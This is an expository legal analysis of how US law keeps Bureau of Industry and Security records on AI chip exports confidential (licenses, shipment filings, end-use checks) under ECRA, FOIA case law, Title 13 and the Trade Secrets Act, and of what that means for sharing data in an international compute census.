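# Confidentiality of US export license data and the limits on sharing it

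## What the Bureau of Industry and Security records about chip exports

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the office of the US Commerce Department that licenses and polices exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 BIS has expanded its controls on the advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence models, though in January 2026 it eased its policy on some sales to China. A company that wants to send such chips to China, or to several dozen other countries, must first tell BIS who will receive them, how many, and for what purpose. US officials later visit some of the buyers. BIS therefore has some information about where the world's advanced AI chips are. Federal law restricts who else may see that information, and the restrictions differ for the public, other federal agencies, Congress and foreign governments. They also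 affect whether the United States could contribute its records to an international count of chips.

BIS works under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The previous statute, from 1979, last expired in 2001, after which presidents kept the controls in force by declaring a national emergency, according to *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021). ECRA has no expiry date. Its section 1761(h) keeps license information from the public unless the Commerce Secretary finds that release is in the national interest.

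BIS issues the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under ECRA. The EAR include a list of controlled goods, each entry with a classification number. Advanced AI chips fall mainly under 3A090, and computers containing them under 4A090. Whether an export needs a license depends on its classification number, the destination and the buyer.

### A chip license from application to closure

Before 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would deny an application to sell Nvidia's H200, a processor for AI data centers, to a cloud company in China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January 2026 BIS rule, replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for the H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. Because of conditions the rule attached, the files on these applications contain more information than most.

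Exporters apply for licenses through SNAP-R, BIS's online portal. The form has 25 numbered blocks, and the instructions for them are in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 748* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The applicant gives its own name and address and those of the purchaser, any intermediate consignee who handles the goods on the way, and the ultimate consignee who receives them. It also names the end user if that is a different party. A bank or freight forwarder cannot be the ultimate consignee. For each item, the applicant enters the classification number, model number, quantity, unit price, total price and a technical description. The end use goes in its own block, where BIS does not accept vague entries such as "research". Part 748, which CustomsMobile reproduces, also provides for supporting documents, including an end-user statement for China.

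For the H200 the applicant must add a good deal more:

- the number of units of that chip already shipped to commercial customers in the United States;
- evidence that the computing power exported to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers have received in the same chip;
- the buyer's procedures for screening its own customers, and its physical security;
- a list of cloud customers who will use the chips remotely and who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other listed places, or have a parent company there.

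So the file can name companies that will never own or touch one of the chips.

ECRA requires other federal agencies to take part in licensing decisions. For dual-use goods, the reviewers are usually the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that BIS give these reviewers access to all relevant information and consult them before changing a license's conditions. Commerce agreed. The recommendation suggests that reviewers did not always have all the relevant information.

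BIS then approves the application, denies it, or returns it without action. The U.S. Code's *Licensing* section requires a procedure that tells applicants the reason for a denial. An approved license has a number and often conditions. It sets the maximum quantity the exporter may ship, but the exporter may ship less or nothing. Modifying a license often requires a replacement license, and the new application cites the old license's number. A total of licensed quantities would have to exclude the original licenses to avoid counting the same chips twice.

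The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 license applications of all kinds in calendar year 2025, in 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports that members of the Semiconductor Industry Association put the average wait for chip exports to allies at 76 days in the first half of 2025. BIS staff expected the January 2026 policy to add about 100 applications a year.

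Exporters must still file and keep records after BIS approves a license. Before H200 chips leave the country, an independent US laboratory must confirm that they perform as the application describes, and the exporter must send BIS the laboratory's certificate. The laboratory may test a sample from each batch. The exporter files a declaration when the goods ship and keeps its own records for five years. If BIS selects the shipment for inspection, the records also cover the inspection at the buyer's premises, and a BIS supervisor closes the inspection file at the end.

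### End-use checks

An end-use check is a visit by US officials to a foreign buyer. ECRA provides for two kinds in *Enforcement*, the section of the U.S. Code that also contains the confidentiality rule. Officials make a pre-license check before the goods ship, to confirm that the buyer is genuine. In a post-shipment verification, an inspector checks whether the goods are there and whether the buyer is using them as the exporter declared.

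The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reports that it completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), covering all goods, not only chips. Of these, 54 were pre-license checks and 1,786 were post-shipment verifications. Export control officers, whom BIS posts to US embassies and consulates, did about 88 percent of the checks. Where BIS has no officer, it may turn to the International Trade Administration, the part of the Commerce Department that promotes US exports. In a report on firearms, the Government Accountability Office saw a conflict in this arrangement, because the same staff may introduce an American seller to a foreign distributor and later have to inspect that distributor.

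The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), a review of controls on Russia and Belarus, divides a check into five steps:

1. An analyst in Washington, an "export compliance specialist", picks a target from shipping records, licensing records and intelligence reports.
2. BIS notifies the foreign government or the company and arranges the visit. In China this needs official cooperation, which Beijing had withheld for over two years before a 2022 change in BIS policy, according to an official quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024).
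3. The officer inspects the site, collects evidence and writes a trip report.
4. The specialist enters the findings and a proposed rating in IMS-R, BIS's case-tracking database, and a supervisor settles the rating.
5. After a bad result, the specialist takes follow-up action against the buyer.

The main part of the result is a rating of "favorable," "unfavorable" or "unverified." "Favorable" means that the buyer is using the item in line with the license and the regulations. "Unfavorable" means that the officer found signs of a violation, such as diversion to another user. "Unverified" means that the officer could not finish the check, for example because the buyer refused access or nobody could find the business. Buyers rated unfavorable or unverified go on an internal watch list. An unfavorable rating should also open an investigative lead, and an unverified rating should lead to a nomination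 for the Unverified List. BIS publishes that list, so a company's name can become public even though the officer's report does not.

Of 676 checks that BIS linked mainly to Russia or Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, 544 had favorable results, 38 were unfavorable and 94 were unverified. The 80 percent favorable share is not a general compliance rate, because the specialists choose shipments that look risky, and they do not all choose in the same way. The auditors found that one specialist searched transactions up to 12 months old, while another went back five years.

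BIS checks few exports to China after they ship. A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), counted 642 post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong from fiscal 2020 to 2024, against some 9.3 million exports, or about one for every 14,600. The 9.3 million includes exports of every kind, so the share checked may well be higher for licensed chips. The records were also in poor order, with 99 of the 642 verifications still open in IMS-R. For 23 of those, covering goods worth $1.75 million, no visit had taken place. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year, and BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. At BIS's request, the Inspector General blacked out enforcement-sensitive details in the public version, which gives the dollar value of the unchecked goods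 but does not identify them.

### Three records that are easy to confuse

A license, a shipment filing and an end-use check can all concern the same crate of chips, and each lacks information that another may contain.

| Record | Who makes it | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| License | The exporter applies and BIS decides | What BIS allowed: parties, model, quantity, price, end use | Whether the goods ever shipped; exports that need no license |
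| Shipment filing | The exporter, when goods leave the United States | What the exporter declared as leaving, and for where | Goods moving between foreign countries; anything after arrival |
| End-use check | A US official on site | Whether the goods were there and in their declared use that day | Buyers whom nobody visited; later movements |

Exporters submit the shipment filing, formally called Electronic Export Information, to the Automated Export System. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Freedom of Information Act Program* page describes this as the system for goods leaving the United States, Puerto Rico or the US Virgin Islands. A chip that goes straight from a factory in Taiwan to a data center in Malaysia creates no such filing, even where US rules require a license for the sale. H200s sold to China under the January 2026 rule do create one because they must pass through a US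 laboratory and leave from the United States.

License records have a different gap because they exist only where BIS requires a license. Until November 2026, BIS required one for advanced chips bound for about 40 countries or sold anywhere to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule in force since November 19, 2026, extended the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and to data centers anywhere that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from the embargoed countries or Macau. TechCrunch estimates the threshold for computing power at roughly the output of 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

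In the five added countries, the new license requirement does not apply to buyers with US headquarters if the exporter meets reporting conditions, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For those chips, the government will have a report instead of a license. It will ordinarily have neither for a sale to a German company's data center in Germany that serves no Chinese customers.

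Commerce began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting chips, in 2024, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. It sought Nvidia's sales records in May 2025 and inspected on site with the Singaporean authorities a month later. Singapore was not then on the list of countries to which chip exports needed a license, so BIS may have had no license file for many of the sales and had reason to ask the seller.

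Export papers can also be false. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through intermediary companies in Southeast Asia. If the charges are right, any export papers that named the intermediaries as the final buyers gave the wrong destination for the chips in those servers.

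### What a compute census would be

In a compute census, several states, or a body they set up, would count advanced AI chips and locate them. Governments that restrict chip exports would want one to see whether chips are reaching buyers they meant to exclude. Governments negotiating limits on AI development would want one too, because nobody can check a limit on computing power without knowing how much each side already has.

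Such a count would need all three US records. Licenses give the names of buyers and their intended uses, shipment filings give the quantities exporters sent, and only the checks involve an official looking for the goods. BIS's specialists already combine the three to choose their targets, though the Inspector General found them doing it largely by hand, with spreadsheets and millions of lines of shipping data. Even together, the records would give only a partial total. They do not track individual chips by serial number, and apart from the domestic figure in an H200 application, they do not cover sales inside the United States or chips outside the reach of US rules.

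The countries where the chips end up may supply some of the missing numbers. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there will have to disclose their power use and their imports of GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI work. A census could then compare what exporters sent to Malaysia with what operators there say they received.

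## The confidentiality rule in the Export Control Reform Act

Anyone, American or foreign, may request a US federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which took effect in 1967, and may sue if the agency refuses. The agency must release the records unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 3 covers records that another statute specifically protects. For BIS's license records, that statute is section 1761(h)(1) of ECRA. Most court rulings on this provision and its predecessors come from cases in which the Commerce Department refused a request for export records and the requester sued.

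### The text, clause by clause

Under section 1761(h)(1), BIS may withhold information it obtains under ECRA "only to the extent permitted by statute". There is a large exception for a class of information that BIS must withhold from "public disclosure" unless the Commerce Secretary determines that releasing it is in the national interest.

Subparagraph (B) defines the class. It takes in information that companies submit or BIS obtains in connection with an application for a license or other authorization, a recordkeeping or reporting requirement, an enforcement activity, or "other operations" under the statute. The U.S. Code then gives five examples:

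1. the application, license or other authorization itself;
2. a company's request for a product classification or an advisory opinion, and BIS's answer;
3. BIS's decisions on licenses, and information about those decisions;
4. information or evidence that officials obtain during an investigation;
5. information that the government obtains or supplies in connection with a treaty or other international agreement.

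For AI chips, the rule covers nearly everything in BIS's own files. An application to sell H200 processors to a Chinese cloud company, including its list of remote customers, falls under the first example, and BIS's decision falls under the third. End-use checks are not among the five examples, but ECRA counts them as enforcement, so an officer's trip report is information from an enforcement activity. The reports that exporters must now file on some unlicensed chip sales to US-owned data centers in Southeast Asia and Brazil come under "reporting requirement". A separate confidentiality statute covers shipment filings.

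Congress did not define "public disclosure". It used "disclosure" in the opening presumption and added "public" only in the exception, which suggests that it meant release to the general public. Later paragraphs of subsection (h) deal with Congress, the Government Accountability Office and other federal agencies, but none mentions foreign governments.

The exception also provides that protected information "shall not be subject to disclosure under section 552(b)(3) of title 5". This wording is odd because section 552(b)(3) is Exemption 3 of FOIA, which agencies use to withhold documents, so the clause, read literally, forbids a kind of disclosure that cannot happen.

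The likely explanation is a change Congress made to FOIA in 2009. FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 3* explains that a statute enacted after October 28 of that year must specifically cite Exemption 3 to qualify as a withholding statute. The drafters of ECRA, which dates from August 2018, seem to have copied the confidentiality sentence from the 1979 export law and clumsily inserted the citation. ECRA still meets the requirement, which is only that the statute cite the paragraph. The government and at least one court accept this. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) includes section 1761(h)(1) and cites an April 2026 decision of the federal district court in Washington. In practice, people read the clause as if it said that Exemption 3 protects the information.

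### Why Congress wrote a list

The Export Administration Act of 1969 had a much shorter confidentiality rule. Section 7(c) barred officials from disclosing information "deemed confidential", or information whose supplier had asked for confidential treatment, unless the head of the agency determined that withholding it was contrary to the national interest. In *American Jewish Congress v. Kreps* (1978), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ended the government's use of this rule to refuse FOIA requests.

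The American Jewish Congress had asked Commerce for the reports that US exporters must file when someone asks them to support a foreign boycott of a friendly country. Commerce released statistical tables on the number and general format of the boycott requests but withheld anything that might identify an exporter. Commerce won in the district court. While the appeal was pending, Congress narrowed Exemption 3 to overrule a 1975 Supreme Court decision, which had allowed the Federal Aviation Administration to withhold records under a statute that left the matter to the agency's own view of the public interest. Under the 1976 amendment, a withholding statute must leave the agency no discretion, set particular criteria for withholding, or refer to particular types of matters to be withheld.

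Section 7(c) failed every part of this test. Agency heads had discretion because they could release information in the national interest. The provision covered any information Commerce obtained under the 1969 law, and Commerce could add to that information at any time by demanding more reports. Congress could not have considered whether secrecy was wise for papers that did not yet exist. "National interest" was no more exact than the "public interest" standard that Congress had just rejected. The judges added that a provision limited to boycott reports might have passed.

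Congress replaced section 7(c) the next year with section 12(c) of the Export Administration Act of 1979. The new section kept the national-interest test but protected only information "obtained for the purpose of consideration of, or concerning, license applications". All other information that exporters had to report became open to disclosure unless another statute protected it.

Congress considered several other versions, which the Ninth Circuit recounted in *Lessner v. United States Department of Commerce* (1987). The White House wanted complete confidentiality. Representative Dan Quayle proposed keeping license data secret for six months and then releasing the countries, the type of goods, the end use and the quantity. The companies' names, the value and the price would stay secret. The House chose a more protective amendment. If Quayle's version had become law and survived into ECRA,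 the number of AI chips that BIS had licensed for each country would now become public after six months.

In 1985, Richard Lessner asked Commerce for a list of the companies and individuals licensed to export to the Soviet Union, but not for what they were selling. He argued that section 12(c) was still too loose, because "national interest" and "concerning" left the choice to officials, and that it protected applications but not the resulting licenses. The Ninth Circuit rejected both arguments. It held that officials' discretion was limited because they had to withhold the information unless releasing it would further the national interest. The class of protected information was narrow enough because Commerce collected plenty of other information that the section did not cover, such as reports of certain commercial agreements with foreign governments. The section also protected the names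 of license holders, because they are a subset of the names of applicants.

The judges thought Congress was mainly concerned that a competitor could combine an exporter's name with public information about the goods and learn a good deal about the exporter's business. FOIA's Exemption 4 already covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information, but an agency relying on it may have to prove that the particular information is confidential. Congress preferred a rule that protected all licensing information without requiring that proof.

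Under ECRA, a requester cannot dispute whether export license information is confidential, so BIS avoids a dispute that the Treasury Department has had to litigate over a sanctions license. In *Government Accountability Project v. U.S. Department of Treasury*, a whistleblower group sought the application and license of an oil company, Delta Crescent. Treasury relied on Exemption 4 to withhold the business information, but the judge declined to rule for the government because the two sides still had a factual disagreement over whether the information was confidential.

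### Licenses filed while the statute had lapsed

Section 12(c) was vulnerable because Congress made the 1979 law temporary. By 2003 the law had lapsed six times, once for six years. Each time, the president kept export controls in place by executive order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives presidents power over foreign trade in an emergency. FOIA's Exemption 3 requires a statute, so an executive order alone does not satisfy it.

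In July 1999, during the six-year lapse, the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group that follows the spread of nuclear and other weapons, asked Commerce for records of all dual-use license applications since January 1995 for exports to China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia. The request covered applications that were approved, denied, suspended or returned without action. For each one, the group wanted the applicant, the end user, the classification number, the value, the stated end use, the agencies that reviewed it and what each had recommended. Someone studying AI chip exports today would want much the same information about chip license applications. Commerce answered four weeks later with aggregate reports on the five countries and withheld the rest.

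The group sued. In November 2000, while the suit was pending, Congress revived the 1979 law and set its expiry date at August 2001, so the law covered the whole lapse. The law had expired again by the time the district court ruled for Commerce in September 2001.

In *Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control v. United States Department of Commerce* (2003), the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal by two votes to one. Judge Judith Rogers wrote for the majority that Exemption 3 is meant to have Congress, rather than the agencies, decide what stays secret. Congress had put a confidentiality provision into every version of the export control law since 1949. When Congress passed the emergency powers statute in 1977, a House committee wrote that the president could use the statute to keep the export regulations in force during a lapse in the export control law, and those regulations had long provided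 for confidentiality. Congress let the law expire because of disputes unrelated to confidentiality. The 2000 renewal only confirmed existing protection, so it did not change anyone's rights retroactively.

The Eleventh Circuit had reached the same conclusion in 2001 in *Times Publishing*, where newspaper companies wanted the names of firms with licenses to export to Cuba and the goods those licenses covered. The court relied on the combination of the confidentiality provision, the expected lapses, and the president's power to bridge them.

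Judge Raymond Randolph dissented, summarizing the majority's position as "The statute has expired but its legislative history is good law." He argued that an expired law could not exempt anything from disclosure. He noted that the emergency powers statute does not mention the export law or confidentiality, and that the House committee report discussed only keeping regulations in force. He also argued that regulations and executive orders are not statutes, regardless of who first drafted their wording.

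Randolph's argument was stronger on the text. A Justice Department guide to FOIA describes a D.C. Circuit precedent that requires judges to find the purpose to exempt in the statute's own words, not in its legislative history, and the majority relied largely on history. The Justice Department's July 2026 list of withholding statutes still includes the emergency powers provision because of the majority's decision, although the language it quotes only authorizes the president to regulate or prohibit trade.

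In 2013, a federal district court in California disagreed with the two appeals courts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had asked BIS for records on exports of surveillance technology, including license applications. The judge ordered Commerce to release what it had withheld under Exemption 3. Commerce appealed, arguing in *Brief for Defendant-Appellant* (Delery, Haag and colleagues, 2013) that Congress had decided by statute to protect licensing information without interruption.

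ECRA ended the lapse problem for new records because it has no expiry date. But section 1761(h)(1) covers information that BIS obtains under ECRA, while the paragraph on congressional access also mentions information obtained under the 1979 law, so a requester could still try the lapse argument on files from before August 2018. The argument would not work for records on advanced AI chips, because BIS's controls on them are more recent.

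### How much wider the new rule is

ECRA protects more than section 12(c) did. On the wording of the two provisions, the differences are these:

| Information | 1979 law, section 12(c) | ECRA, section 1761(h)(1) |
|---|---|---|
| License applications and decisions | Protected | Protected |
| Classification requests and advisory opinions | Protected if they concerned a license application | Protected by name |
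| Reports and records that BIS requires without a license | Generally not protected | Protected |
| Evidence from investigations and other enforcement work | Protected if it concerned a license application | Protected |
| Information connected with treaties | Protected if it concerned a license application | Protected by name |

The change matters for chips that move without a license. Under the 1979 wording, a report on an unlicensed sale, or an inspection of unlicensed servers in Singapore, would have been hard to describe as information "concerning" a license application. ECRA's confidentiality rule covers both.

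The phrase "other operations" is broader still, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tried to apply it as widely as possible. Husch Blackwell, a law firm for the Chinese memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies Corporation (YMTC), tested that approach. In December 2022 a multi-agency committee chaired by BIS had put YMTC and its Japanese subsidiary on the Entity List, the list of foreign parties to whom exports need special licenses. Husch Blackwell asked in September 2023 for the final proposals behind that decision, and its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024) describes the requests. BIS found 553 pages and at first withheld all of them, citing Exemption 3, classification and two other exemptions. It later released ten pages in full and 124 in part, and then seven more.

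The export-control trade journal WorldECR reports in *US court rejects BIS bid to withhold Entity List documents in FOIA* (2025) that Judge John Bates of the federal district court in Washington ruled against BIS in October 2025. BIS had argued that the memoranda were information "submitted or obtained in connection with" the committee's work, or derived from such information. Bates called this "too expansive a view". He accepted that Congress's five examples were not a complete list, but said the information had to come from an operation or activity similar to them. BIS had not explained enough about the memoranda for him to tell whether it did.

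Bates gave two reasons from the statute's history and purpose. Congress wrote into ECRA a policy that the export control system must be transparent, and it had refused Commerce's earlier request for an exemption for "all information" under a predecessor law. Bates denied judgment to both sides and declined for the time being to read the documents himself.

Other arguments support his reading. If "other operations" covered everything BIS does under ECRA, the presumption of openness at the start of the provision would apply to almost nothing. BIS also has its own reason to prefer a narrower reading, because a class that included whatever BIS obtains would look much like the 1969 formula that failed in *Kreps*.

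Bates's ruling has not put the statute's status in doubt. On April 7, 2026, the court issued another decision in the same case, which the Justice Department now cites for section 1761(h)(1). The department's three other citations are all appeals court rulings on the 1979 law, and its description of the protected information, "license applications under the Export Administration Act", also comes from that law. The case law on ECRA itself is thin. It comes from one judge's court and concerns memoranda written for a listing decision. An AI chip license falls under the first of Congress's five examples, so a FOIA request for one would almost certainly fail.

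Even a requester with a good claim will probably have to wait. Agencies have 20 working days to respond unless there are unusual circumstances. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fiscal Year 2026 Quarter 3* (2026), BIS received 86 FOIA requests between April and June 2026, processed 71 and had 180 in its backlog. At that rate, BIS would need more than seven months to clear the backlog alone. Husch Blackwell was still in court two and a half years after it wrote to BIS.

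### The national-interest release

Under ECRA, only the Commerce Secretary can decide to release protected information in the national interest. BIS's regulations, as Delery and colleagues quoted them in 2013, let either the Secretary or the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who runs BIS, approve a release of licensing information. An administrative order in the same regulations mentioned only the Secretary.

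Subsection (h) contains no criteria for the Secretary's decision. In *Lessner* the judges wrote that officials should look in part to Congress's findings and declarations of policy. ECRA's include both protecting national security and running a transparent system, so a Secretary could use them to justify almost any choice. Subsection (h) also doesn't require the Secretary to warn the company, hear its objections or publish reasons.

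An exporter who objected to the release of its records would also find it difficult to challenge the release in court. Companies normally challenge federal decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside arbitrary ones. Congress excluded functions under ECRA from that law's provisions on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review, with narrow exceptions, so the company would need some other ground, such as a constitutional claim. The exclusion does not cover FOIA, so people who request the records can still sue if the government refuses to release them.

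In the FOIA cases, officials who considered release decided against it. In the 1970s the Secretary saw no "constructive purpose" in publishing the boycott reports. In the 1980s an under secretary determined that naming the holders of Soviet licenses would not be in the public interest. No judge in these cases ordered the government to make the opposite finding.

The closest thing to a general release came in October 1976, while the export law had lapsed, when President Gerald Ford directed Commerce to open boycott reports to public inspection from then on, except for some proprietary information. Congress wrote a similar rule into law the next year. The episode suggests that officials could open a whole category of records at once instead of deciding company by company. Section 1761(h)(1) does not limit the Secretary to releasing single records, though no court has considered a category-wide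 release under ECRA.

### What BIS publishes, and the rule for arms exports

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) posts annual reports, an annual analysis of licensing and trade by country, advisory opinions under ECRA, and the letters in which it charges companies with violations. Congress listed advisory opinions among its five examples of protected information. Investigations are another example, and charging letters draw on them. BIS says it posts these documents for "transparency and public education" and does not cite a national-interest determination. Presumably it considers a document publishable once it has removed the confidential parts, or when publication is part of the enforcement process.

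Country totals raise fewer difficulties. Commerce has released statistics while withholding the underlying records since at least the *Kreps* case, and the Wisconsin Project received aggregate reports without a dispute. The rationale is that a total identifies no company, which is true when many companies export many kinds of goods to a country but much less true of advanced AI chips. Nvidia is the only company that makes the H200, so a figure for H200s licensed to China would disclose the size of Nvidia's licensed business there even if it didn't name the company. The judges in *Lessner* worried about this combination of a known exporter and a little information about its goods. BIS could reduce the problem by publishing one figure for all advanced chips, or by delaying publication, as Quayle suggested in 1979.

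The State Department licenses exports of weapons and other defense articles under the Arms Export Control Act and follows a different confidentiality rule, *Disclosure of information* in the Code of Federal Regulations. Much like the 1979 law, the rule requires the department to withhold licensing information from the public unless the Secretary of State determines that release is in the national interest. But the names of the countries, and the types and quantities of defense articles for which the department issues licenses, are public unless the Assistant Secretary for Political-Military Affairs determines that their release would be contrary to the national interest.

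The number of missiles licensed to a given country is public by default, while the number of AI chips is secret by default, though an official can override the default in either case. Neither rule makes the full license application public. The difference is hard to defend on security grounds, since missiles are at least about as sensitive as processors. It makes more sense as commercial protection, because dual-use exporters sell mainly to private customers and compete for them.

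The State Department has also used its national-interest power to make two standing determinations in its regulations, so it does not have to decide each case. One covers giving information to foreign governments for law enforcement or regulatory purposes, and the other covers sharing it with foreign governments and US agencies within export control regimes such as the Missile Technology Control Regime.

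## Other laws that protect shipment filings and trade secrets

If the Commerce Secretary found that releasing BIS's file on a sale of H200s was in the national interest, section 1761(h)(1) of ECRA would no longer bar the release, but other laws would still apply to parts of the file. A separate statute protects data from exporters' shipment filings, which can end up in BIS's records because its analysts use the filings to choose buyers for end-use checks. The prices and customer lists in the application are business secrets, and a federal employee who discloses them without legal authority commits a crime. The file may also name individuals, draw on intelligence reports or hold evidence for a prosecution.

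### Who can release a shipment filing

Exporters submit shipment filings under Title 13 of the U.S. Code, which covers the census. The Census Bureau uses the filings to compile trade statistics, and other agencies use them to enforce export controls. Section 301(g) of Title 13 exempts exporters' declarations "(or any successor document), wherever located" from public disclosure, unless the Secretary of Commerce determines that the exemption would be contrary to the national interest. The electronic filing is the successor document, and the words "wherever located" give a copy held by BIS or the customs service the same protection as the Census Bureau's own.

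Congress added this provision in *Public Law 96-275* (1980) to close a gap in the 1979 export law, which protected the declarations only if Commerce obtained them by June 30, 1980. Congress passed the new law on June 17, and it took effect on July 1. In the House debate on the 1979 law, Representative Alexander warned that foreign competitors would gain most if the declarations were public, because their own would stay confidential. *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* (1981), a Department of Justice legal opinion on the 1979 law, includes his remarks.

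The Secretary has delegated the decision to the Director of the Census Bureau, according to the Census Bureau's *Data Confidentiality Notice* (2009). Under the procedure described in the Department of Commerce's *System of Records Notices* (2009), several levels of Census managers review an agency's request for the data before the Director decides. The agency signs a memorandum that limits what it may do with the filings. The Census Bureau then checks the agency's safeguards, including by an on-site inspection, before it sends any filings, and repeats the check periodically. The agency may not disclose the filings publicly, except to US courts when a prosecution for export violations requires it. As of 2009, the Census Bureau had released filings in this way only to US government agencies.

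The Census Bureau's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2022) lists BIS as a regular recipient of shipment filings, so BIS holds a large amount of shipment data that it has no authority to pass on. To share filings on H200 exports with another government, the United States would need approval from the Census Director or the Secretary, in addition to any finding under ECRA for the license records.

Under ECRA the Secretary must find that release is in the national interest, while Title 13 requires a finding that continued secrecy would be contrary to it. The difference is probably small in practice, because the regulation on shipment filings treats the two tests as equivalent. The regulation also requires the official to count confidentiality and national security as important elements of the national interest.

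Both statutes may apply to a single filing. According to the Federal Register (2014), the export filing system also includes data that other agencies collect under their own laws, and those agencies' disclosure rules apply to that data. A filing for a licensed chip export includes the license number and the classification number, which BIS could plausibly treat as licensing information.

### Why section 9 does not cover shipment filings

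Title 13 of the U.S. Code also has a much stricter rule, section 9, which protects the answers that people and businesses give in censuses and surveys. Officials may use the answers only for statistics, may not publish anything that identifies a respondent, and may let only sworn Commerce Department staff see individual reports. There are a few statutory exceptions, but none for the national interest. If section 9 governed shipment filings, the Census Bureau could not give them to the customs service to catch smugglers.

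Section 9 almost certainly does not govern export filings. It covers information that people furnish under "this title", but it is in chapter 1 of the title, and exporters file under chapter 9. The U.S. Code's *Relationship to general census law* (2023) lists the only general census sections that apply to chapter 9. The list includes sections 1 to 7 and section 11, but not section 9.

The list of sections that apply to trade data includes section 214, which sets penalties for wrongful disclosure of census information. This is weak evidence that Congress wanted some of the census secrecy to apply too, because Congress wrote that "only" the listed sections apply. Congress would also have had no need to add section 301(g) in 1980 if section 9 had already kept the filings secret.

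Whether section 9 covers shipment filings matters for ECRA's sharing duty. Under section 1761(h)(3), officials who obtain information relevant to enforcing export controls must pass it to the agencies that enforce them. Subparagraph (B) exempts information covered by section 9 and leaves tax return information to the tax code, according to the U.S. Code. The duty therefore leaves out shipment filings if section 9 covers them. Otherwise, the exemption applies to other data, such as companies' answers to the economic census.

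Some of that other data would be useful for a compute census. Every year the Census Bureau matches export records with its Business Register, which contains federal tax information, to build a database of exporting companies. The company-level entries probably come under both section 9 and the tax code, so a national-interest finding could not authorize their release. The Census Bureau publishes only tables from this database, after a disclosure review.

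### Giving filings to foreign governments

Paragraph (c) of *Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information* (15 CFR 30.60) prohibits the exporter, its authorized agent and its representative from supplying a filing "to foreign persons or foreign governments for any purpose". It does not mention federal officials.

Paragraph (a) forbids any federal officer, employee, contractor or agent to disclose a filing without authorization to anyone except the party that supplied it. An official who breaks this rule faces civil penalties under paragraph (f), which makes an exception for disclosures under paragraph (e). Paragraph (e) lets the Secretary or a delegate make filings available in the national interest, with safeguards to limit how far they spread, and does not restrict who may receive them. So a BIS or Census employee cannot send a filing to Tokyo on their own initiative, but the Secretary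 or the Census Director could probably authorize it.

There is a case for a narrower reading. Paragraph (a) mentions authorization in a sentence about "other federal agencies", and the Census Bureau's statements are stricter than the regulation. The Census Bureau's *Foreign Trade Regulations (FTR)* (2025), a rule that updated the regulations, states in a comment that a foreign person may never have a filing for any purpose. However, the comment explains a note to another section, and the rule left paragraphs (a) and (e) of 30.60 unchanged. Section 301(g) itself restricts only public disclosure. The Secretary could remove the doubt by amending the regulation, since Title 13 allows the Secretary, with the agreement of other departments, to set rules on the confidentiality and disclosure of trade data.

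The prohibition has no such exception for exporters, and foreign governments have tried to get around it. The Census Bureau's *Disclosure of Electronic Export Information (EEI) to Foreign Entities and Foreign Governments* (2022), a notice to exporters, reported an increase in requests from foreign governments for copies of filings. It told exporters to refuse and supplied a letter they could show to the requesting government. Exporters may still hand over an invoice, a commercial loading document or the transaction number that the system assigns to each filing.

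A country counting its imported chips could therefore collect much of the same information from the seller's commercial papers. If the United States cooperated, the two governments could also use the transaction number to help match their records of a shipment without the importing country seeing the filing.

The Census Bureau already sends record-level trade data to one foreign government. It sends Canada's statistical agency detailed records of US imports from Canada, with 86 fields each, every time it processes import data, which is five times for each statistical month. Canada sends back data on US exports to Canada. Under Commerce's 2009 notice, Canada may use the records only for statistics and receives an altered version of the importer's identification number. The exchange shows that the Census Bureau can run such a system, but it offers little legal precedent for sharing chip export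 data, because the customs service authorizes the release of the import records and section 301(g) covers only export filings.

### The Trade Secrets Act

The Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, prohibits federal officers and employees in any agency from disclosing business information they learn through their work "in any manner or to any extent not authorized by law". This information includes trade secrets, processes, operations, the identity of a person or firm, confidential statistical data, and the amount or source of income, profits and losses. The maximum fine was $1,000 when the Justice Department reviewed the law in 1981, but by 2009 Commerce listed it as $100,000. An offender can also go to prison for up to a year, and the text quoted in 1981 required removal from office.

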